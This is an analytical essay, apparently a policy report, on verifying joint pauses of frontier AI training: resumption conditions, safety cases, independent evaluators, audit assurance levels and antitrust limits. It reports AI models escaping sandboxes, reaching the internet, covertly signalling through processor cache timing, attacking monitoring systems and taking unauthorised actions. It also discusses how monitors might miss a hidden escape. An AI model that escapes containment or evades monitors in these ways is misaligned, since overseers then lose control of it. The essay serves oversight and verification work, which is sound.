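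The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, but disclosed this only on 23 October. Such a gap would matter a great deal in a joint pause, because if Alder restarted without telling Birch for 22 days, 100,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier could do 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three quarters of the computation needed to reach the limit.

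The evidence for restarting came from OpenAI's own attacks on its defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to try to break out. The models found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), move between systems and reach the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents in separate sandboxes communicated by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut frontier training off from the internet, giving its models a stored copy of web pages instead. It also built a central control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese technology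 site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

This is far more detail than OpenAI gave in August, and finding so many vulnerabilities suggests that the testing was serious. But OpenAI chose the attacks, ran them with its own models and decided when the repairs were good enough. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without the monitors noticing. That conclusion doesn't rule out a route that takes more effort.

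Part of the restriction is still in place. OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it didn't explain what those safeguards would be, according to Engadget.

### Anthropic's pause of risky training environments

Anthropic's pause was narrower. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations. It then stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own evaluations too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company also paused "higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models for several weeks". An RL environment is a task and the simulated setting in which a model practises it. Anthropic announced no limit on its other environments or on pretraining.

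During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that flags attempts to probe or escape an environment. By 31 August, "the majority of RL" had resumed. Some environments were still awaiting human review, and others were awaiting a better version of the classifier. These are the most concrete resumption conditions that either company gave, since an auditor could ask for each environment's review and compare its date with the restart. But a completed review can still be wrong, and Anthropic admits that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

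Anthropic had used a similar procedure in April, when it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and required each one it repaired to pass a new review before it could be used in another training run. An outsider could have confirmed the freeze from the code's history, but not from that alone whether training continued during the freeze.

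The company later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that it made the decision independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). To confirm a delay, a verifier needs the original start date, preferably from a plan written before anyone thought of delaying. Otherwise a company whose new data centre was six weeks late could announce a delay that would have happened anyway.

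In its August post, Anthropic doesn't say who decided on the pause either. It announces a planned independent review with METR, which would cover the security incidents but not whether the training had stopped.

### What the companies' records could have settled

An auditor with access to cluster schedulers and checkpoints could have checked some of these statements in an afternoon, but others would have needed their terms defined first.

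| Statement | Record that could confirm or disprove it | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused RL on its latest models "intended for deployment" for two weeks | Job records and checkpoint dates | Which models, and which two weeks |
| OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August | The job record for that run | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI paused inference with tool use, "defined broadly" | Records of the tools each model could use | What counts as a tool, and which models |
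| Anthropic paused "higher-risk" environments for "several weeks" | A list of environments with risk ratings from before the pause | Where higher risk begins, and how long the pause lasted |
| Anthropic resumed "the majority of RL" | The compute log | Whether this means most environments, runs or chip-hours |
| OpenAI had put its new safeguards in place before restarting | Security settings and tests | Whether the safeguards were good enough |

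The dates are the easiest to check, provided the verifier has a complete list of jobs.

The triggers are harder to verify. Nobody disputes that the incidents happened, but OpenAI's Critical level refers to exploits in "many" hardened systems without saying how many, whereas Alder and Birch count ten networks out of 100. OpenAI also said in September that it would slow or stop development when continuing posed an "unacceptable safety risk", a promise it could hardly break if it decides for itself which risks are unacceptable.

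Neither company capped the work that continued. OpenAI allowed "smaller-scale" training, which could include a run nine tenths as large as the one on hold, and either company could have moved the freed chips to other capabilities research. Even OpenAI's figure for the compute used by its new monitoring is hard to interpret. The company put it at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI didn't say how much of its total compute that is. The monitoring would use 2 percent of the total if OpenAI monitors a tenth of its compute, and 10 percent if it monitors half.

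Neither company published a list of all its models, sites and outside research as part of its pause, so a verifier had no declaration to compare with chip sales or power use. No agreement required such a list, so neither company broke an agreement by not publishing one. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, fairly describes both companies as pausing the parts of their work that they couldn't trust, which is much less than a full pause.

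The companies also weren't relying on each other. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic didn't disclose until the end of the month that it had paused some training too, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Its pause followed the July incidents, so it had probably stopped some training while it was still defending its pace. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has since cited its pause as a costly decision made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

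A company that pauses alone can restart whenever it likes, so it has little reason to hide a training job. It may have reason to exaggerate a small halt, especially when it is preparing to sell shares, as both companies were. Under an agreement with Birch, however, Alder would be tempted to make a running job look as if it had stopped. The 2026 pauses did not show whether a verifier could detect this from a company's records, or whether a company would stay paused while it suspected its rival of cheating.

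### How to check a resumption condition

The verifier needs the condition in writing before the company builds its safeguards. Otherwise the company can finish some improvement and claim that this was the condition all along. The verifier also needs to know which model and which training run the company wants to restart, because a safeguard that contains an early checkpoint may not contain a later one.

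The verifier can then check whether the safeguards cover every job that is about to restart, since even a monitoring system that works perfectly gives no protection on jobs it doesn't cover. This mostly means comparing the list of jobs with the list of monitored jobs, but the verifier has to do it again after the restart, when staff are under pressure to get experiments running.

Testing whether the safeguards work takes longer. OpenAI's August rules call for an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The whole response, including the 35 seconds for the stop control, could take about an hour. An evaluator could stage harmless escapes without warning, including at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and time the response.

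OpenAI has tried something like this by replaying the Hugging Face incident. Its new system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying this attack, so the verifier should use attacks that the system's designers haven't seen. An hour would also be too slow to stop a future model that could do the same damage in 20 minutes.

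OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests simulating the original evaluation, and Astra never did. As with Alder and Birch's 300 networks, the strength of Astra's result depends on the number of tests and on whether the model knew it was being tested. Zero attempts in 20 tests, for example, would still be consistent with a true rate of 14 percent.

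Even after good tests, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A list of passed checks doesn't show why passing them makes the restart safe.

### Safety cases

A safety case is supposed to supply that explanation. It has four main parts:

- The claim states what is safe enough, under which conditions and for how long.
- The argument breaks the claim into smaller premises and explains why they support it.
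- The evidence supports each premise, for example with test results or records.
- The assumptions are what the argument takes for granted.

Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on the practice of older industries and want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. They tie a safety case's argument to "a given context", which matters for a pause because an argument that a model is safe in a sealed training environment doesn't show that staff can safely let it use the company's internal network.

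On 28 September, during its pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because AI systems change in unexpected ways as they become more capable.

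The guidelines cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests, set levels at which this blocks further work, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. Storing transcripts this way would also help a verifier, since it would preserve evidence that a company might later want to delete. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to pretraining or the use of finished models.

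IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The veto rule is strong as written but may be weaker in practice, because every reviewer works for the company that loses money while the run is stopped. thezvi doubts that the guidelines would be enough, but thinks that fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of where it is now.

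OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development. The post says these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group may not see all of them. OpenAI's leaders later proposed shared standards that would require every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of capability. InfoCom notes that the leaders left open how to enforce those limits.

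### Alder asks to restart

Suppose that Alder and Birch amend their resumption clause so that a company must also give the verifier a safety case for the training it wants to restart. Alder claims that its next eight weeks of training, in which its model will attempt ten million tasks, are acceptably unlikely to lead to a break-in at another company. It argues that a break-in could happen only if the model tried to escape, the sandbox failed, and the monitoring missed it.

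| Premise | Alder's evidence | How the verifier could test it | What would still need judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries to escape | No attempts in 1,000 tempting tasks | Write new tasks and run them on several checkpoints | Whether the model behaves the same when it knows the task is real |
| The sandbox holds | No escapes in 30,000 attacks | Bring other specialists and other models to attack it | Whether they have missed a kind of attack that nobody knows yet |
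| The monitoring catches an escape in time | No misses in 150 staged escapes | Stage new escapes without warning | Whether real escapes would look like the staged ones |

With no failures observed, the 95 percent upper limits are about 0.3 percent for attempts, one in 10,000 for escapes and 2 percent for misses. If all three rates were at their limits, ten million tasks would produce an average of 30,000 attempts, three escapes and 0.06 undetected escapes, and the chance of at least one undetected escape would be about 6 percent. The true chance could be much lower because the rates may be below those limits.

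But the calculation assumes the monitoring is as good at catching a real escape as a staged one. A model that can escape may also be able to hide it. The verifier can test this by leaving a hole in a copy of the sandbox and telling the model to get out without setting off an alarm. If the monitoring missed five of 20 such escapes, the expected number of undetected escapes would rise from 0.06 to 0.75, and the chance of at least one would rise to about 53 percent. The verifier would then have good reason to refuse the restart, even though all of Alder's original evidence was true.

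If the monitoring caught all 20, the verifier would know more about the model that Alder has today, but the training is meant to produce a better one. Alder could promise to stop every week and repeat the tests on the latest checkpoint, which would limit how far the model could improve between tests. The verifier would still have to judge how much the model might improve in a week, and Alder and Birch would have to agree on how large a chance of a break-in to accept.

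## Independence, legal authority and the response to a finding

When the verifier tells Birch that Alder has stopped a training run, or can safely restart one, Birch can't check most of the evidence itself, so it will want to know who pays the verifier, who chose it, what else the verifier sells to Alder and whether it can publish what it finds. If the verifier reports a breach, somebody also needs the authority to act on it.

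### Who pays the verifier and who chooses it

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to let outsiders in. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly.

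On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The signatories set three minimum conditions. Frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should not have other significant business with them, and it should not accept any reward that depends on its findings.

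Accenture appears to fail the second condition. It already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That group presumably does better when customers trust Anthropic's models, which gives Accenture a reason to evaluate them leniently. The third condition is less strict than it seems because it allows Anthropic to pay a fixed fee.

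ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that one of Anthropic's reasons for working with Accenture is the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI. The deal isn't exclusive, Accenture will do similar work for other developers, and Anthropic expects laboratories to have several evaluators at once. Anthropic said that it was paying directly because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Urgency is a fair reason not to wait for a public fund, but a weaker reason to choose a business partner. The Decoder reported that in June Anthropic itself had proposed that the law require every frontier developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it.

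METR, which moved into Anthropic's offices in October, comes closer to that standard. It takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, makes a similar complaint about the whole field, arguing that the outside auditors and Anthropic grew out of the same movement and remain personally connected. The piece offers little evidence that these connections have changed any finding. A rival might still worry about them, though, and refusing payment doesn't remove them. Alder and Birch could reduce the problem by choosing the verifier jointly and letting either company object to a member of the team.

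A verifier paid a fixed fee can still be better off financially if it stays silent about a breach. Suppose it expects to earn $25 million from Alder over the next five years, and reporting a breach would have a 60 percent chance of losing it the contract. Reporting would then cost it $15 million on average. If a cover-up had a 20 percent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the verifier $50 million in other business, staying silent would cost it only $10 million on average. If Alder couldn't end the contract or choose the next verifier, reporting would cost the verifier nothing, even though Alder would still pay the fee.

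Free choice also lets a company look for a lenient verifier. Suppose each of five firms has an independent 10 percent chance of overlooking a breach. A firm assigned at random would miss it 10 percent of the time, but if Alder can consult all five before choosing one, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will miss it. Anthropic's June proposal included a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent this.

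### How other industries handle the same problem

Financial auditing shows what can go wrong. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. The act also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Companies still pay for their own audits, but a committee of the board of directors, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts, now hires the auditor.

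| Inspector | Who pays | Who chooses | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear inspectors | Mostly the plants, through fees to the regulator | The regulator | The plant and its records | The regulator can order a shutdown |
| US bank supervisors | Mostly the banks, through fees to regulators | The regulators | Books, systems and staff | Regulators can order a bank to stop a practice |
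| Auditors of US public companies | The company | A committee of its board | Accounts, records and staff | They can refuse to approve the accounts |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | It can publish findings |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Under discussion in September | Under discussion in September |

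Nuclear plants also pay for their own inspections, but a plant can't switch to a more lenient regulator. Paying therefore gives it much less influence than a company has over an auditor it can replace.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators with bank examiners and admits that the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that examiners keep most of their findings confidential. They can still be effective because their agency can order the bank to change. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends on what it can publish.

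### What the verifier may publish

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators as they worked.

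Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve full reports and that it redacts confidential information as standard practice. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

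Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Newer evaluators start on a lower tier, where they investigate narrower questions and need approval to publish. On the middle tier, they get more information and no longer need approval.

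METR's terms are a good model for a verifier, with two reservations. The first is that Anthropic keeps model architecture off limits, although Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. A verifier needs the number of parameters to estimate a training run's computation from the model itself, and Alder could classify that number as architecture. The second is that Anthropic treats details of training and computing power as trade secrets. Those details are the main evidence that a pause is real, so the public might get the verifier's verdict without most of the reasons for it.

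Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for colleagues outside the company to review the findings. Charnock et al. recommend such review to guard against evaluators growing too friendly with their hosts. OpenAI's November pilots give evaluators narrower rights to publish and to approach staff.

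### Whether employees can talk to the verifier

On 8 October three OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, published a letter about their dismissal the week before. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The Wall Street Journal's original report, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI had parted with the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

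Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that researchers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

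OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders said, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. They said they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, but declined to argue individual cases in public, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR, but in November it signed METR up for one of its pilots.

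The dismissals may make other employees more cautious, whoever is right. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones (CNBC, 2026). Such caution would make a verifier that relies on staff less likely to learn of hidden work. In the earlier example of a secret project known to 200 people, halving each person's chance of reporting it would cut the chance that anyone does from 87 to 63 percent.

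OpenAI may well have had a good reason to act, and companies need to punish leaks. Alder and Birch could distinguish leaks from cooperation by stating in their agreement that employees are authorised to tell the verifier anything about the five claims. An independent arbitrator could review any dismissal of someone who had spoken to the verifier. In October, METR made the related proposal that developers allow private interviews with staff.

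### Four grades of assurance

Even an independent verifier may have seen too little to be sure. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. They define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

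- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. This is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
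- AAL-3 takes still fewer assumptions for granted, but isn't yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything significant. It isn't feasible yet either.

Verifying a pause requires a high grade of assurance, because deceiving the verifier may be worth billions of dollars to Alder. An AAL-2 audit might find that the large jobs in Alder's records had stopped, but Birch would also want to know that the records were complete. Only an AAL-4 audit is meant to rule out significant deception. Until such audits exist, Alder and Birch would have to combine weaker audits with evidence from chip sellers, power suppliers and governments, or choose restrictions that a company can't easily evade.

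Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. This would suit a pause well. The finding that Alder has stopped might lapse after two weeks, or as soon as Alder connects a new data centre, so Birch would never have to rely on a report from before the change.

To protect independence, the paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard contracts, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. It also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could take away a bad auditor's accreditation. Several of its authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose services would be in greater demand under the plan. The plan may still be right, but evaluators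 shouldn't make the final decision on how much evaluation is enough.

The immediate problem is finding enough qualified people. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and that Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew this year from eight to roughly 30. The embedded teams and log audits described earlier would need about 105 people to cover five developers, more than twice METR's staff, not counting those needed to test models for the trigger.

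Independent evaluators are gaining money faster than staff. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Accenture can hire on a larger scale, and some of the work, such as matching chip inventories to invoices, is closer to ordinary auditing than to AI research. A verifier could leave that work to accountants and keep its scarce specialists for disputed experiments and model tests. The accountants would still need to have no other business with the developer.

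### Why a joint pause may break competition law

If Alder and Birch were American companies, their lawyers might object to the agreement before a verifier arrived. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

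Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could class a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, in which case even a compelling safety justification would be unlikely to save it. It cites one especially discouraging precedent from 1978, when the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. So even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count a lower risk of catastrophe in the agreement's favour, because the risk has nothing to do with competition.

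Holland & Knight thinks the wording of an agreement matters, because a court would view a commitment to slow down collectively much less favorably than one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timeline. The second is legally safer, but it isn't a joint pause, because it leaves Alder free to continue development.

The existing exemptions are narrow. Holland & Knight says the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection. The Act covers joint ventures in research, production and standards development. Courts judge these ventures under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government in advance faces claims for actual rather than triple damages. Alder and Birch might use the Act to build a common test for the trigger or a shared monitoring tool, but it is a poor fit for a promise by each company to stop its own separate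 research.

An independent verifier removes part of the legal risk. If Alder and Birch exchanged their training plans directly, the exchange might look like collusion, whereas a verifier can read both sets of plans and give each company only a verdict. Alaga and Schuett hoped that separate contracts with one auditor might reduce the risk further. However, courts can infer an agreement among rivals from their separate contracts with a go-between, an arrangement lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Birch would find it hard to deny such an agreement if its contract required it to stop whenever Alder's model failed a test.

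Government involvement can do more, depending on its form. If a statute requires each company to stop, the companies don't need an agreement with each other. An antitrust waiver from Congress could also protect a voluntary agreement, and Amodei's first essay mentions both waivers and government mediation. Informal encouragement offers much weaker protection. In the *Socony-Vacuum* case of 1940, oil companies accused of fixing prices pointed out that federal officials had known of their scheme. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval by officials gave them no immunity. The companies that signed the White House accord would be unwise to treat it as permission to pause together.

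As Holland & Knight points out, a company can admit embedded evaluators without coordinating with anyone. This may partly explain why evaluators arrived within weeks of Amodei's essay, while there is still no agreement on what they would have to enforce.

### What the law requires of outside assessors

Current US law is mostly about disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York require frontier developers to publish summaries of their tests, safety frameworks and reports on their models. Anthropic's June proposal would also require developers to engage independent evaluators regularly.

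In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills involving independent verification organisations (IVOs), private groups that a government licenses to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. One creates a framework for IVOs and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. The laws may help Birch tell a qualified verifier from an unqualified one, but neither a licence nor registration gives a verifier the power to halt a training run. IVOs are also a key part of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom developed the idea of IVOs and helped draft the bill, argues that without government oversight evaluators may start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their customers.

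The European Union comes closer to having the power to stop development. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, and can require a company to restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market. The accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and commits signatories to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. That commitment covers training, but each developer judges its own model, and its rivals don't have to stop if it stops.

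The White House accord encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor but doesn't compel them to. The former CFIUS official writing in Homeland Security News Wire contrasts it with CFIUS's agreements with foreign investors, which by law must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord leaves others to create these conditions. An auditor hired under it could report that a company had trained a dangerous model, but the accord itself would impose no penalty.

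### Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November, Amodei proposed federal legislation based on five principles, which cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under the proposal, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or used a new one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training as well as releases, subject to a "well-defined administrative process" that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.

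HotAir notes that the embedded evaluators could be government employees or licensed private bodies. The difference matters for a pause because a licence can free an evaluator from depending on the developer's goodwill only if the developer can't hire another licensed body after a bad report.

The fourth principle would impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A verifier would need the wait's start date and records of every internal use of the model. The rule would also have to cover checkpoints, or a company could use a nearly finished model before the wait began. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

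The fifth principle is closest to a conditional pause, even though Amodei rejects pausing AI development as a whole. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each one. If a model passed a threshold without those safeguards, the agency could block its training or deployment. In the terms of Alder and Birch's agreement, the threshold is the trigger, the blocked training is the restricted work, and adding the missing safeguards is the resumption condition. But Amodei's version would apply to each company separately, so if Alder's model passed the threshold, Birch could continue with a less capable model until that model passed it too.

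Critics doubt both the plan and Anthropic's commitment to it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the proposed waiting periods would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Westover and Sheffield argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so judging models one by one would legitimize dangerous work. This is a serious objection to any capability trigger, including Alder and Birch's. Amodei's plan would handle it better if the agency could treat an inconclusive test as a failure.

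Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the essay but says Anthropic's lobbying conflicts with it. According to him, the only federal bill the company has supported was an October industry draft that would have let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei's fifth principle would let an agency act earlier. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which is a fairer test of the company's position than either the essay or the October draft.

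thezvi agrees with several of the principles but doesn't see what would give the audits teeth. Companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law while avoiding its purpose, and the worst an auditor could do might be to notice. The bill's chances are also uncertain. Stanton reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but one of the academics Stanton interviewed, Steven Cohen of Columbia University, expects President Trump to veto any AI regulation.

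### What happens after a finding of breach

Suppose that on the twentieth day of the pause the verifier finds a new checkpoint of a banned model, dated two days earlier. It first secures copies of the checkpoint's fingerprint and the job records, so that nobody can alter them. Then it asks Alder for an explanation, since a copying error can change a file's date, and gives it perhaps 24 hours to reply. After that, the answers to three questions depend on the arrangement:

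| Arrangement | Who learns of the finding | Who can contest it | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, and the public if METR publishes | Anthropic can respond and redact, but not veto | Anthropic |
| Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor | All participating developers | The accused company, as far as the contract allows | The auditor, under the contract |
| Amodei's proposed law | The agency | The company, through an administrative process | The agency |
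| US nuclear regulation | The regulator | The plant's owner, at a hearing and then in court | The regulator |

Birch needs to hear about a finding against Alder quickly, because it falls further behind every day. But if the verifier tells Birch before Alder has had a chance to answer, a clerical error could end the pause. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving a company structured opportunities to correct factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions. Alder might show, for example, that the checkpoint was a copy of an old file, but it shouldn't be able to negotiate over whether a real training run counts as a breach.

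A forbidden training run takes 29 days, so Alder could complete two during a 60-day appeal. The stop therefore has to take effect before the appeal. US nuclear regulators can already make an urgent order effective immediately while the owner contests it. If the verifier thinks a breach is 80 percent likely, an immediate stop is worthwhile whenever letting a real breach continue would do more than a quarter as much harm as stopping an innocent company.

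Alder and Birch could write such a stop into their contract, with a financial penalty for breaching it. If Alder would gain $5 billion from an undetected breach and the verifier catches half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed $5 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the verifier catches nine in ten, a little over $550 million is enough. But the penalty depends on a court enforcing it, and a court that found the agreement illegal under the Sherman Act would probably refuse.

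### Whether a finding should bind

Evaluators that only report need no new statute, so they can start work now. Employees may speak more freely to an evaluator who can't shut down their project, and several evaluators can publish conflicting opinions without leaving a company under conflicting orders. If an evaluator makes a mistake, the company can respond in public and keep working.

Evaluators' findings may also change nothing. METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds, but it had no power to make the company act. In a pause, a report is more useful because Birch can respond to it. If both companies would rather pause together than race, an honest report may be enough to keep them paused.

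Binding findings deter more cheating, but they also make every error more harmful. Alder's lawyers would contest each finding, and the verifier might demand near-certainty before accusing anybody, which would let more breaches through. It could also face a lawsuit it can't afford. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Even with that protection, it would be risky to let a private organisation with 50 employees decide alone whether one of the world's most valuable companies may continue its main research.

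Dividing the task between the verifier and a public agency would avoid some of this. The verifier would decide the facts, such as whether Alder had trained the banned model after the deadline, and a finding against Alder would trigger a short automatic stop. The agency would then hear Alder's objections and decide whether to extend the stop, lift it or impose a fine. The agency would need some technical staff of its own, or it would repeat whatever the verifier told it.

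The agency matters most when a company has cheated. Under a private contract, Birch's quickest response to a breach by Alder is to restart its own training, which takes away Alder's advantage but exposes the public to two dangerous training runs instead of one. An agency could stop Alder while Birch stayed paused.
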